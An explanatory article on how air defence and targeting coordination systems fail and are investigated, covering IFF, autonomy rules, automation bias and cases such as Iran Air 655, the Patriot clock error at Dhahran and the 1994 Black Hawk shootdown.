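# Failures of automated coordination in air defence and airstrikes, and how they are investigated

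## How air defence and airstrikes are coordinated, and how failures are investigated

Air defence means finding aircraft and missiles, working out whose they are, and destroying the hostile ones before they reach their targets. An airstrike is an attack from the air on something on the ground. For both, armed forces rely on coordination systems, the software and data links through which units share sensor data, identities, targets and orders. These systems and the people using them can fail by hitting the wrong thing, such as the airliner Iran Air 655 in 1988 or a school in the Iranian town of Minab in 2026, or by letting a real attack through. Friendly fire is an attack by a force on its own or allied units.

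Most of the procedure below is American, because the United States publishes much of its doctrine and its forces appear in most of the cases.

### From radar echo to missile launch

A radar sends out a pulse, an aircraft reflects a little of it, and the delay of the echo gives the distance. A single echo could be a flock of birds, so the software keeps a running record of each detected object. This record is a track, with a number, a position, a speed and, later, an identity. To decide whether a new echo belongs to an existing track, the software works out where the object ought to be by now:

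predicted position = last position + velocity × elapsed time

An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second should be one kilometre further on after four seconds. The software searches there and, if it finds an echo close enough, updates the track. An error in the clock or the speed makes the software search in the wrong place.

No single radar covers everything, so units exchange tracks over data links, which are radio networks such as Link 16. These networks also carry electronic-warfare data, units' reports about themselves and visual sightings, as Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice+Data Link Networking* explains. Sharing tracks can also spread errors. If two ships' estimates of their own positions are inconsistent by a few kilometres, one aircraft can appear on everyone's screen as two tracks. Labels are shared along with tracks, so one operator's mistaken "hostile" can reach every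 unit on the network. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) calls for a common data link for identification, but says no single node should be the only channel.

Identifying aircraft is the hard part. In their manual on air and missile threats, the Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish positive identification, which relies on physical evidence, from procedural identification, which relies on whether the aircraft follows the rules. The best-known positive method is identification friend or foe (IFF). A unit transmits a coded radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back the correct reply. Military modes use encryption so that an enemy cannot fake the reply.

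A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is only weak evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with the previous day's code, and airliners have no military transponder. This weakness was well known, and in 2001 a Pentagon requirements council told the services to strengthen their procedures for Mode 4, the encrypted military mode of the time. This led to the Air Land Sea Application Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002).

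When other methods don't identify an aircraft, crews can use procedural identification. Planners publish corridors, altitudes and times for friendly aircraft, and crews compare each track's path and speed with them. Crews treat an aircraft that follows the rules as friendly, and may treat one that breaks them as hostile unless somebody has positively identified it. They can also extend one aircraft's identity to others flying with it, which the Joint Chiefs describe as "guilt by association".

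Some systems assign identities automatically, including the U.S. Army's ground-based Patriot missile system and Aegis, its counterpart on Navy warships. The Joint Chiefs accept this as a way to reduce workload when the sky is crowded, but warn that it can lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians, or protection for enemy aircraft mislabelled as friendly.

The software then ranks the tracks that remain suspicious, typically by how soon each could reach something worth defending. Firing requires two further permissions. Commit authority lets a commander prepare an engagement, for instance by sending a fighter towards the track. Engagement authority lets the commander order the shot. A headquarters can delegate commit authority while keeping engagement authority for itself.

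The weapons control status is a standing order that sets how certain units must be of a target's identity before they fire. Under "weapons hold", they fire only in self-defence or on a superior's order. Under "weapons tight", the normal setting, they fire only at tracks identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly, so a friendly aircraft can be shot down even if nobody has wrongly labelled it hostile. American units generally pass this status by voice and text chat, separately from the tracking data that shows what is in the air.

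### Approving a shot and stopping one

Some weapons need a person to approve each shot, while others select targets and fire unless a person stops them. The U.S. Army's manual for the Patriot, a system designed for the air threat of the 1980s, describes both arrangements, as semiautomatic and automatic modes of engagement. A distracted crew lets an attack through if the weapon needs approval to fire, and lets a mistaken shot go if the crew can only veto it.

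The Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapons are in Directive 3000.09, which sorts weapons by the operator's role, not by how advanced the technology is (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The human is "out of the loop" if the weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention, and "on the loop" if a person supervises the weapon and can stop it. The 2023 definition, given in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), counts supervised weapons as autonomous too, because they need no operator input after activation. An earlier version of the directive allowed supervised weapons to defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, when a supervisor has the least time to intervene, but not to select people as targets.

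Public debate often blurs these categories, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues. The categories may also change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

### How a building becomes a target

A planned airstrike takes days or months instead of seconds. It starts in a target database, the official list of sites that forces may attack, which records each site's location, function and date of last review. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), analysts give each site an identifier, open an electronic folder on it, establish what it does for the enemy and choose the exact points that weapons should strike.

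Target vetting may come next, to check that the intelligence on the site is accurate and current. The Joint Chiefs treat vetting as optional and intend it for sites at high risk of being mistaken for something else or of serving civilians as well as soldiers. They argue that vetting every target would overload the intelligence agencies and leave too little attention for the risky cases. The commander may strike even if the agencies express doubts.

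A board or similar body then validates the target by checking whether it fits the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Planners also consult the no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. The list includes only places that somebody has recognised as protected, so if the database lists a hospital as a barracks and nobody has added the hospital to the no-strike list, consulting the list will not reveal the error.

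Specialists then match a weapon to the target and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes to the secretary of defense or the president. Military lawyers advise throughout. The commander approves a ranked list of targets, and units receive their orders. If someone learns that a target is no longer lawful, the attackers must cancel or suspend the strike. If much time has passed since validation, the intelligence agencies should get another chance to object. Staffs use a shorter version of this process for targets that appear during the day's operations, often with less information about the target.

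Afterwards comes battle damage assessment, in three phases:

- Phase 1 covers physical damage. Analysts report a hit or a miss, usually from a single source, within one to two hours of receiving the information.
- Phase 2 covers function: can the site still do its job, and how long would repairs take? This report draws on several sources and is due in four to six hours.
- Phase 3 covers the larger system, such as an air defence network or a fuel supply, and comes out daily.

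Analysts must also report civilian damage, but they answer the main questions on the assumption that the target was the right one. If a bomb lands precisely on a misidentified building, they count it as a "hit" in phase 1 and may well find in phase 2 that the building has stopped working.

Software now helps with much of this. A decision-support system ranks or recommends options and leaves the formal decision to a person. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* describes versions built on artificial intelligence, in which a variety of AI tools take in, generate and share the information that staffs act on. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs warned against "the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise". The usual name for this danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said in Democracy Now!'s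 *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that people are "prone to just accepting recommendations". This is an expert's remark in an interview and doesn't measure how often that happens, but it is a reason to ask what anyone who approved a recommendation had time to check.

### Four kinds of cause

The cases in later sections turn on four kinds of cause, and an invented example of each may help.

A software defect is a flaw that stops software from doing what its designers intended. For example, if a programmer confused metres with feet in one type of message, an airliner cruising at 10,000 metres would appear on a distant screen at 10,000 feet, less than a third of its true height.

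Software has a design fault when it works as its designers intended but the design does not suit the conditions in which it is used. For example, designers might program a system to classify every aircraft that strays five kilometres from its corridor as hostile, which is sensible over a closed battlefield. If an army then installs the system near a civilian airport where thunderstorms push airliners off course every week, the system will classify those airliners as hostile.

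Software that works correctly can still produce the wrong result if its data is outdated or wrong. For example, a database might list a building as a fuel depot when the owner sold it six years ago and it is now a furniture workshop.

Finally, people can make mistakes even when the system's output is correct. For example, the screen may show track 4127 as friendly and track 4172 as hostile, but a tired operator types the wrong number.

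One event can involve all four causes. For example, a transport aircraft might be flying home at night when a software defect removes its friendly label as it passes from one radar's coverage to the next. By design, the software treats any unlabelled track outside a corridor as hostile. The corridor file is a day old, so the aircraft appears to be outside. The screen still shows its true speed, which is far too slow for the cruise missile the crew expects, but the officer in charge does not check it. The aircraft would probably land safely if any one of the four were corrected. An investigator could therefore truthfully name any of them as "the" cause, and that choice determines whether the remedy is new code, a new rule, a better database or a court martial.

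Official lists divide the causes of failure differently. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, as excerpted by the Federation of American Scientists, includes human error, coding errors and degraded communications, but also "human-machine interaction failures", which fall somewhere between a design fault and an operator's mistake. AI makes the two harder to separate. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that treating human error as separate from the AI used in targeting may be a mistake, because the software has already shaped the intelligence that people judge. On that view, the legal duty to take all feasible precautions to verify a target extends to the system's accuracy. The argument seems right, but an investigator still has to establish what the software contributed in each case.

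### What a crisis changes

Crews run short of time first. A missile that comes over the horizon 20 kilometres away at 250 metres per second leaves 80 seconds for everything from detection to interception. As the number of tracks rises, each gets less attention. When jamming or damage breaks data links, units carry on in degraded operation, with some sensors, links or functions missing. A crew that has lost its link may also have lost the only report that identified a track as friendly.

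Then there is the expectation of attack, whose effect a little arithmetic makes plain. Suppose that every hostile aircraft fails to answer IFF, and that 5 per cent of the others fail too. If one aircraft in a thousand is hostile, an aircraft that does not answer is hostile with a probability of

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 2 per cent.

If one in ten is hostile, the same calculation gives 69 per cent. So a crew that expects an attack has reason to read more into a missing reply. But if the crew's expectation is wrong, nothing on the screen corrects it.

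Commanders sometimes knowingly accept a higher risk of friendly fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that when many aircraft and cruise missiles attack at once, commanders may have to accept less certain identification, and more friendly fire, to keep even one attacker from getting through. Investigators therefore have to ask whether the commander chose to accept that risk or the crew gradually relaxed its identification of targets without such a decision.

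### Command and safety investigations

A command investigation is a military inquiry, ordered by a commander, that finds facts and may recommend discipline. In the U.S. Army it usually follows Army Regulation 15-6, under which the commander appoints an officer to collect statements and documents and decide what more likely than not happened. A safety investigation exists only to prevent a recurrence, and its witnesses are usually promised that commanders will not use their statements to punish them. Civil air accident investigations under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention have the same purpose and do not apportion blame.

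In an inquiry ordered by a commander, witnesses who fear a court martial have good reason to say little, and the commander may belong to the chain of command whose decisions are in question. Witnesses speak more frankly to a safety board, but the board keeps much of its reasoning from the public and from the victims' families. The U.S. Air Force often runs both kinds of investigation after a crash. The safety board passes its factual evidence, without the protected testimony, to a separate accident board that publishes a report.

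Both need much the same material, for different reasons.

| Evidence | Command investigation | Safety investigation |
|---|---|---|
| System recordings: tracks, labels, key presses, times | What the crew had in front of them when they acted | Whether the software behaved as its designers intended |
| Voice tapes | Who gave which order, and with what authority | What the crew believed, and what they misheard |
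| Interviews | Statements that can support discipline | Protected accounts of why an action made sense at the time |
| Software versions and settings | Whether the unit ran an approved version in a permitted mode | An exact copy on which engineers can reproduce the fault |
| Target folder and database history | Who last reviewed the entry, and who approved the strike | How an old entry survived the checks |

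The software version used in an engagement is easy to overlook or lose. A unit in combat restarts its computers, records over old data and installs the next update, often within days. Unless somebody has copied the system first, engineers cannot rerun the engagement on the same code, and asking the operator may be their only way to tell a software defect from an operator's mistake.

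## 1988 to 1991: Iran Air 655 and the Patriot clock error

On 9 November 1979 the computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, displayed a mass Soviet raid because somebody had accidentally fed a training scenario into the live system. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, until commanders saw six minutes later that no satellite had detected a launch. On 3 June 1980 a chip failed in the equipment that passed NORAD's warnings to other command posts. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages formatted like real warnings but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip turned some of the zeros into twos, according to Hart and Goldwater's report to the Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Bomber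 crews started their engines, and did so again on 6 June when NORAD reproduced the fault. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the defense secretary told the president that engineers had by then installed a program to recognise a repeat, but that it did not do so immediately. NORAD moved its software testing to a separate site, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) by Congress's audit agency, GAO (now the Government Accountability Office). It also removed the missile count from the test message and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. Bomber command told its duty officers to check NORAD's warnings against the sensors before alerting crews. In each of these alerts people caught the machines' error within minutes. On the USS Vincennes in 1988, the crew reached the wrong answer even though the ship's computer had the right one.

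### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The Vincennes was an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, where the U.S. Navy was protecting tankers during the war between Iran and Iraq. Its crew had good reason to expect an attack. Iraq had mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, and commanders had since told their captains that they did not have to wait for the first shot. In the last week of June 1988 Iran moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and the air force. Intelligence reports warned of something unusual over the Fourth of July weekend.

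The fullest account of 3 July is *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), by the admiral whom U.S. Central Command sent to investigate. That morning Iranian gunboats fired on a helicopter from the Vincennes. At 10:13 Iranian time the Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery opened fire on two groups of boats, and the Vincennes entered Iranian waters during the fight. At 10:17 Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late, with 290 people aboard. Its route led towards the ships. Distances below are in nautical miles, each about 1.85 kilometres.

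- 10:17. The ship's radar detects an aircraft 47 miles away at 900 feet. An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders require for every track that starts in Iran.
- 10:19. The crew begins radio warnings on the military distress frequency, and a minute later on the international one.
- 10:20. The sailor responsible for identification reports an F-14 on the internal voice circuit. Another member of the crew types "F-14" next to the track on a large screen.
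- 10:21. Officers tell the task force commander that they will shoot at 20 miles unless the fighter turns away. The commander agrees but wants them to warn it first. Somebody in the room jumps up and says "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raises a hand to show that he has heard.
- 10:22. The aircraft comes within 20 miles. Rogers waits.
- 10:23. Somewhere inside 15 miles, the petty officer who coordinates information about air tracks starts reporting that the aircraft is descending.
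- 10:24. Rogers turns the firing key at five seconds past the minute. Two missiles leave about 17 seconds later and hit the aircraft at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship. Everyone on board dies.

Rogers had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. For much of that time he was watching the boats, which he thought were more dangerous. One of the ship's guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. The turn knocked books and loose equipment off the desks in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew was fighting.

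The aircraft never answered the ship's warnings. Its silence strongly influenced Rogers, but it was weak evidence of hostility, much like a missing IFF reply. Only four of the nine warnings went out on the international frequency, which ships were supposed to use for airliners. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably not listening to it, because they were still climbing and had two control centres to talk to. He also found that the Navy's standard wording did not make clear which aircraft a ship was addressing.

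### What Aegis recorded and what the crew reported

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Aegis records on tape much of what passes through it, and analysts compared the tapes with the crew's testimony and the report the ship sent after the engagement.

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Height as Rogers fired | Above 12,000 feet and climbing | About 7,800 feet and descending |
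| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF reply | Only Mode III code 6760, which the control tower had assigned to the airliner | Mode II code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s |
| Path | Inside the civilian corridor, between three and four miles from its centre line | Off its route and moving into an attack position |

The public also heard the crew's version first. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that the aircraft had been diving, that it was outside its corridor, and that it was flying at more than 500 miles per hour. Fogarty's findings contradicted all three statements, as the Los Angeles Times pointed out in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

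There is little reason to doubt the tapes. An engineer from the Navy's own Aegis program office led the team that explained them to Fogarty, which is not ideal, but the crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had seen much the same thing. Its sailors remembered a climbing aircraft with a Mode III code in the 6700s. Two took it for a "Haj" flight, the crews' name for this regular service, and recalled telling the officer in charge, who did not remember hearing it. The captain of the Sides judged the aircraft harmless. His decision was easier than Rogers's because the aircraft was not heading for his ship, but he also considered that F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships and that the aircraft was emitting no radar signals.

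### Where the false reports came from

The F-14 label probably arose because the identification operator was listening for IFF replies from the wrong area. His separate IFF unit accepted replies only from an area he selected. When the track appeared, he set the unit to Bandar Abbas and left it there for almost 90 seconds. The marker on his radar screen followed the airliner out to sea, but the listening area stayed at Bandar Abbas because he had to move it by hand. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying radio signals much further than normal that day, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have answered with Mode II code 1100. The operator attributed the reply to the airliner, although Aegis never did.

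He also checked the list of civilian flights. The schedules the Navy had sent its ships listed Flight 655 as departing at 9:50, but it left at 10:17.

The track number may have caused further confusion. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, while the Sides reported the same aircraft over the data link as 4131. Within about a minute the computer on the Vincennes matched the two tracks, adopted 4131 and dropped 4474. At 10:21 the British destroyer HMS Manchester joined the link and used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles away. Anyone on the Vincennes who called up the old number would now have read the height and speed of that plane instead. At least one operator called it up, for five seconds, and saw data for an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported a speed of 445 knots for the airliner, though the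 similarity may be a coincidence. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the link because no second aircraft carried the number 4131, but this does not rule out that somebody read out data for 4474 by mistake.

Altitude was the best clue, since an airliner leaving Bandar Abbas would be climbing and an attacker might well be descending. Rogers and his senior officers followed the battle on four screens, each 42 inches square, which showed a track's identity, course and speed but could not show its current altitude. That appeared only as a number on a small readout at an operator's console, among about ten other items. To find out whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read the number, wait, read it again and compare.

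Rogers got the altitude by voice. A petty officer was reporting a descent. He had decided to use "every open spot" on the circuit in case the boats distracted the officers from the aircraft, and by the end he was yelling. The officer Rogers trusted most on air defence sat beside him, directly in front of a readout. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote that a quick look at the readout would have shown the altitude increasing. The officer did not look, and testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning people he had worked with and found reliable.

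Some of the crew's memories were certainly wrong. Fogarty traced one recollection of 7,800 feet to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when it was falling into the sea. That explains a figure remembered afterwards, but not the reports of a descent that several people heard before the launch.

Fogarty offered more than one explanation for those reports. The petty officer may have mixed up altitude and range on his readout, or may have called out only the range, which was falling by about a mile every ten seconds. Someone who heard "eleven, ten, nine" over a noisy circuit could easily have taken the numbers for altitude in thousands of feet.

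The best-known explanation is "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty had asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings closed. They suggested that a person under stress who is already convinced of a story may unconsciously distort new information to fit it. Once the petty officer believed the aircraft was an F-14, he expected it to descend and attack. Three others on watch supported his report, but Crowe doubted that they had all reached that view independently.

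The idea is plausible, and it fits how one doubtful IFF reply shaped everything that followed, but it is hard to test. The tapes show that the petty officer's own readout displayed a rising altitude, so his report of a descent did not come from a faulty display. Investigators can't tell from the tapes whether his perception was distorted, he misread a column, or he made a careless call. There is no such record for the most senior people, because analysts could not extract the data from the consoles of Rogers and the two officers beside him.

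### "It functioned as designed"

Some critics had suspected that Aegis malfunctioned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*, but Fogarty concluded that it had performed excellently and "functioned as designed". If Rogers had relied only on the computer's information, he might not have fired. Time reported the result from leaks under the title *Blaming Men Not Machines*.

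Officially, though, nobody was to blame, at least on the American side. Fogarty found no negligence, because Rogers had acted reasonably on what people told him. The Pentagon did fault one officer for not adequately verifying the information that he gave the captain, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported. Crist had gone as far as an administrative censure of one officer, and a memorandum published with Fogarty's report instructs him to withdraw it. Crowe assigned the principal responsibility to Iran, for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. (The United States later settled Iran's lawsuit without admitting liability, according to Wikipedia's *Iran Air Flight 655*.)

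Crist and Crowe disagreed about whether the false altitude had mattered. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe called the misreading the most puzzling mistake of the day but doubted that it had decided the outcome. The aircraft came from a military airfield, flew straight at the ship during a battle and did not answer, and he believed that Rogers would have treated it as hostile even without the F-14 label. If Crowe is right, better reporting or a better screen would not have saved the airliner, and the cause would be the rules that let a captain fire at an unidentified aircraft because it kept approaching.

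Critics who see a design fault in the displays accept that Aegis worked as its designers intended, but argue that the design did not suit a crowded gulf with an airport on its shore. Much of their evidence is in the official report. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider putting altitude on the large screens and making the IFF listening area follow the selected track. Crowe also wanted an indication of "ascending" or "descending". After visiting a mock-up with the defense secretary, he called for more "human engineering" so that officers would not have to keep shifting their attention between displays. Fogarty came very close to describing a design fault, although he did not call it one, when he wrote that the Navy's tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones were designed mainly for the open ocean, and that its weapons often react faster than its sensors can evaluate a target.

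Two other details support the same conclusion. First, the air corridor was 20 miles wide, but the crew had drawn it on the screen as a single line, and Rogers thought it suspicious that the airliner was a few miles from the centre. Second, an inexperienced officer sat at the console for coordinating air defence, because Rogers had moved his best people to other seats. As the aircraft closed in, a colleague pressed a button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar for the missiles, but the system would not assign one because the officer had not completed the authorisation. The officer kept pressing "assign" and "engage" when the system was prompting him to select a weapon, and pressed the right button only after Rogers had turned the key. We can't determine from the tape whether he lacked training or the prompt was poor.

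Aegis had correctly measured all along whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, which was what the crew needed to know. Crowe defended the system on the fair grounds that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify a type of aircraft, but the crew did not need to know the type.

### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, it wounded another 97, and no Patriots were fired. The battery protecting the Dhahran air base had been running for more than 100 hours without a restart. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) attributed the failure to an error in how the battery's computer calculated time.

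When a Patriot radar first detects something that could be a Scud, the software uses the elapsed time to predict its next position. The radar then processes only the echoes from a limited region around that point, called the range gate. If it finds an echo there, the software classifies the object as a Scud, and otherwise it drops the object as a false alarm.

The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. To get seconds, the software multiplied the count by 0.1, and this is where the trouble began. In binary, 0.1 never ends, just as one third never ends in decimal:

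0.1 = 0.000110011001100110011001100…

The computer stored numbers in registers of 24 bits, which left room for 23 digits after the point, and it simply cut off the rest:

stored value = 0.00011001100110011001100

The stored value is too small by 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.000000095. So for every tick of the clock, the calculated time fell behind by about 95 billionths of a second. In 100 hours there are

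100 × 60 × 60 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks,

and the total error is

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds.

Accounts differ on how far a Scud travels in a third of a second because they assume different speeds. GAO gives the distance as 687 metres. It does not state the speed it used, but every line of its table implies about 2,000 metres per second, and *Floating-Point Arithmetic & the Patriot Missile Failure* (2023) uses that speed to get the same result. Elsewhere in its report, GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour (1,676 metres per second), which would make the distance 576 metres.

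| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in GAO's table (metres) | Shift at 3,750 mph (metres) | Shift as a share of the range gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 576 | 250% |

The last column matters more than the metres. Israeli crews had measured a 20 per cent shift after eight hours, and the error grows in proportion to time, so the other percentages follow whichever speed is right. Army officials told GAO that a Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent. At Dhahran it was five times that. (Anyone who checks GAO's table will find that its calculated time for 100 hours is misprinted as 355,999.6667 seconds. It should be 359,999.6567.)

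### Why the error did not cancel out

In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), the computer scientist Skeel pointed out a gap in this explanation. To predict where a missile will be, the software needs the time between two radar pulses, not the time the battery has been running. If the clock is a third of a second slow at both pulses, subtracting one reading from the other cancels nearly all of the error. Over an interval of one second, about a millionth of a second would remain, in which a Scud moves less than two millimetres.

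Skeel made inquiries and found that programmers had already partly fixed the problem. When they adapted the original code, which was about 20 years old, to track fast ballistic missiles, they added a routine that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed this routine in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. The software could therefore convert the time of one pulse with the accurate routine and the time of the other with the old one.

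Suppose that two pulses are exactly one second apart, just as the battery reaches 100 hours. With the old conversion for both, the software computes

359,999.6567 − 359,998.6567 = 1.0000 seconds.

With the accurate conversion for the later pulse only, it computes

360,000.0000 − 359,998.6567 = 1.3433 seconds.

The software then calculates the Scud's position as if it had flown for an extra third of a second, so the radar searches more than half a kilometre too far along its path. If the programmers had left the inaccurate conversion throughout the code, instead of replacing it in only some places, the drift would have cancelled out and the battery could have tracked the missile.

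GAO did not mention the partial correction, although its staff had examined the relevant code. The University of Texas's *Disasters due to rounding error* says that GAO told "less than the full story" and refers readers to Skeel. GAO and Skeel agree on the size of the error, but their accounts suggest different lessons for engineers. GAO attributed the failure to a computer that was too imprecise for the job, while Skeel considered the computer precise enough and blamed an incomplete change made under wartime pressure.

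### Two weeks' warning

The Army's Patriot Project Office in Alabama knew about the shift before the attack, having received the Israeli measurements on 11 February. Officials there confirmed the loss of accuracy and released corrected software on 16 February. But they assumed that other crews, unlike the Israelis, did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time. According to GAO, they never used the Israeli data to work out how long a battery could run before it became useless. The shift was 20 per cent after eight hours, and at that rate it would reach 50 per cent after 20 hours.

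On 21 February the office sent all Patriot users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and promising new software. The message did not specify a number of hours. Officials told GAO that they had seen no need for more detail because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The crews could have removed the error by switching the computer off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero.

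According to Saǧlam's *Deadly Round-Off Error* (2016), the new software left the United States on tape on 23 February and reached Riyadh the next day, but it did not have the highest delivery priority. It arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The warning had come from Israel because Israeli commanders attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders in Saudi Arabia refused to, fearing that the recorders would cause a shutdown, so the battery at Dhahran left no recording of its failure. The Army and GAO had to reconstruct the failure from the code and the running time. Their explanation is convincing because the clock drift alone is more than enough to lose a Scud. *Patriot info* (Orr, 1991) summarises an earlier theory from the magazine Aviation Week that this Scud flew faster than the limits set in the software. Without a recording, it is hard to prove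 that speed played no part.

### Were the two verdicts right?

The investigators had different instructions. Fogarty concentrated on what Rogers believed when he fired and whether it was true. A House subcommittee asked GAO whether a software problem was involved and, if so, what it was. Neither investigation was likely to produce a complete account of responsibility. One way to test their answers is to change one factor at a time.

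If the officer beside Rogers had looked at his readout, he would have had good reason to question the reported descent, without any change to Aegis. To that extent, the verdict that people were at fault holds. But if the large screen had shown the word "ascending", several people would have had the contradiction in front of them while the petty officer was shouting. Even with the crew just as frightened and just as sure that the aircraft was an F-14, it is hard to believe that nobody would have spoken up, although Crowe may be right that Rogers would have fired anyway. Fogarty's finding that the system worked is true of the radar and the computer, but it is much less convincing for the system as a whole, which was supposed to get the right information to the captain.

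Correct code would have let the battery at Dhahran track the Scud, and so would restarting the faulty code every eight hours. The Army knew enough to order those restarts two weeks earlier. GAO's conclusion explains why the computer lost the missile, but not why a battery with a known fault was still running after 100 hours. GAO reported the vague message and the unfounded assumption behind it, but did not count them as the cause.

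The fault in the Patriot also had two parts. The first was a software defect: the programmers had meant to make the timing more accurate, but the mixture of old and new time conversions made it worse. The second, underlying part was a design made for other conditions. Engineers had built the Patriot to move around Europe, stay in one place for a few hours and shoot at aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour. In Saudi Arabia, the Army left it in place for days and used it against missiles two and a half times as fast.

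The crew at Dhahran had far less chance to prevent the disaster than the crew of the Vincennes, where the men around Rogers could have checked a shouted report against a correct display. Saǧlam recounts that the Dhahran crew were expecting the Scud because another unit had tracked it as it flew past, but nothing appeared on their screens. They had no track to fire at, and they could have guessed why only if they had known about the clock error.

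The clock error explains why the Patriot battery never launched, but a launch might not have saved the soldiers. During the war, the Army claimed that Patriots intercepted 80 per cent of Scuds over Saudi Arabia, and it later lowered the figure to 70 per cent. According to testimony to Congress quoted by the University of Notre Dame, the rate may have been below ten per cent, "perhaps even zero".

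## 1994 to 2003: friendly aircraft shot down over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, batteries using the Patriot system, which had missed the Scud at Dhahran, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar. Official investigators had attributed the Vincennes shootdown mainly to the crew and the failure at Dhahran mainly to the computer. In these later cases several safeguards failed together, so an explanation based on one main failure did not fit.

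### Two helicopters nobody mentioned

After the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition kept Iraqi aircraft out of northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. Each day, fighters were supposed to search the no-fly zone by radar before any other coalition aircraft entered. An AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew directs other aircraft, circled over Turkey. Its crew had to identify unknown aircraft and warn friendly ones of threats. An officer known as "Duke" flew with them to observe and report for headquarters, and had the authority to stop fighters from attacking.

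The Army's Black Hawks did not fit this routine, as GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) explains. They carried people and supplies to Kurdish villages on uncertain schedules, so the daily flight order listed "as required" instead of flight times. On 14 April two of them left Zakhu for Irbil with American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser. The AWACS crew knew the helicopters were in the zone, but the pilots of the two F-15s arriving to search it did not.

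The pilots picked up slow-moving aircraft on radar, got no lasting friendly reply to their IFF signals, and twice told the AWACS that they had unknown contacts. Nobody on the AWACS mentioned the Black Hawks. The helicopter crews did not hear these exchanges because they were on a different radio frequency.

Each pilot then made one pass to look at the helicopters. The leader, Captain Eric Wickson, told GAO that he looked for three or four seconds. His wingman, Lieutenant Colonel Randy May, stayed farther away and looked for two or three. The Black Hawks had fuel tanks mounted where an Iraqi Hind attack helicopter carries weapons. Wickson mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds and asked May to confirm. May answered "Tally two". He later said he meant only that he could see two helicopters. Each pilot fired one missile and destroyed one helicopter.

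The F-15 pilots were not under the time pressure that Captain Rogers faced on the Vincennes, where he had less than four minutes to decide. The helicopters were flying away from the Kurdish security zone and threatened nobody. According to the mission director, the F-15s could have gone back to Turkey, refuelled and still caught them before they left the no-fly zone. May told GAO, "We should have taken another pass."

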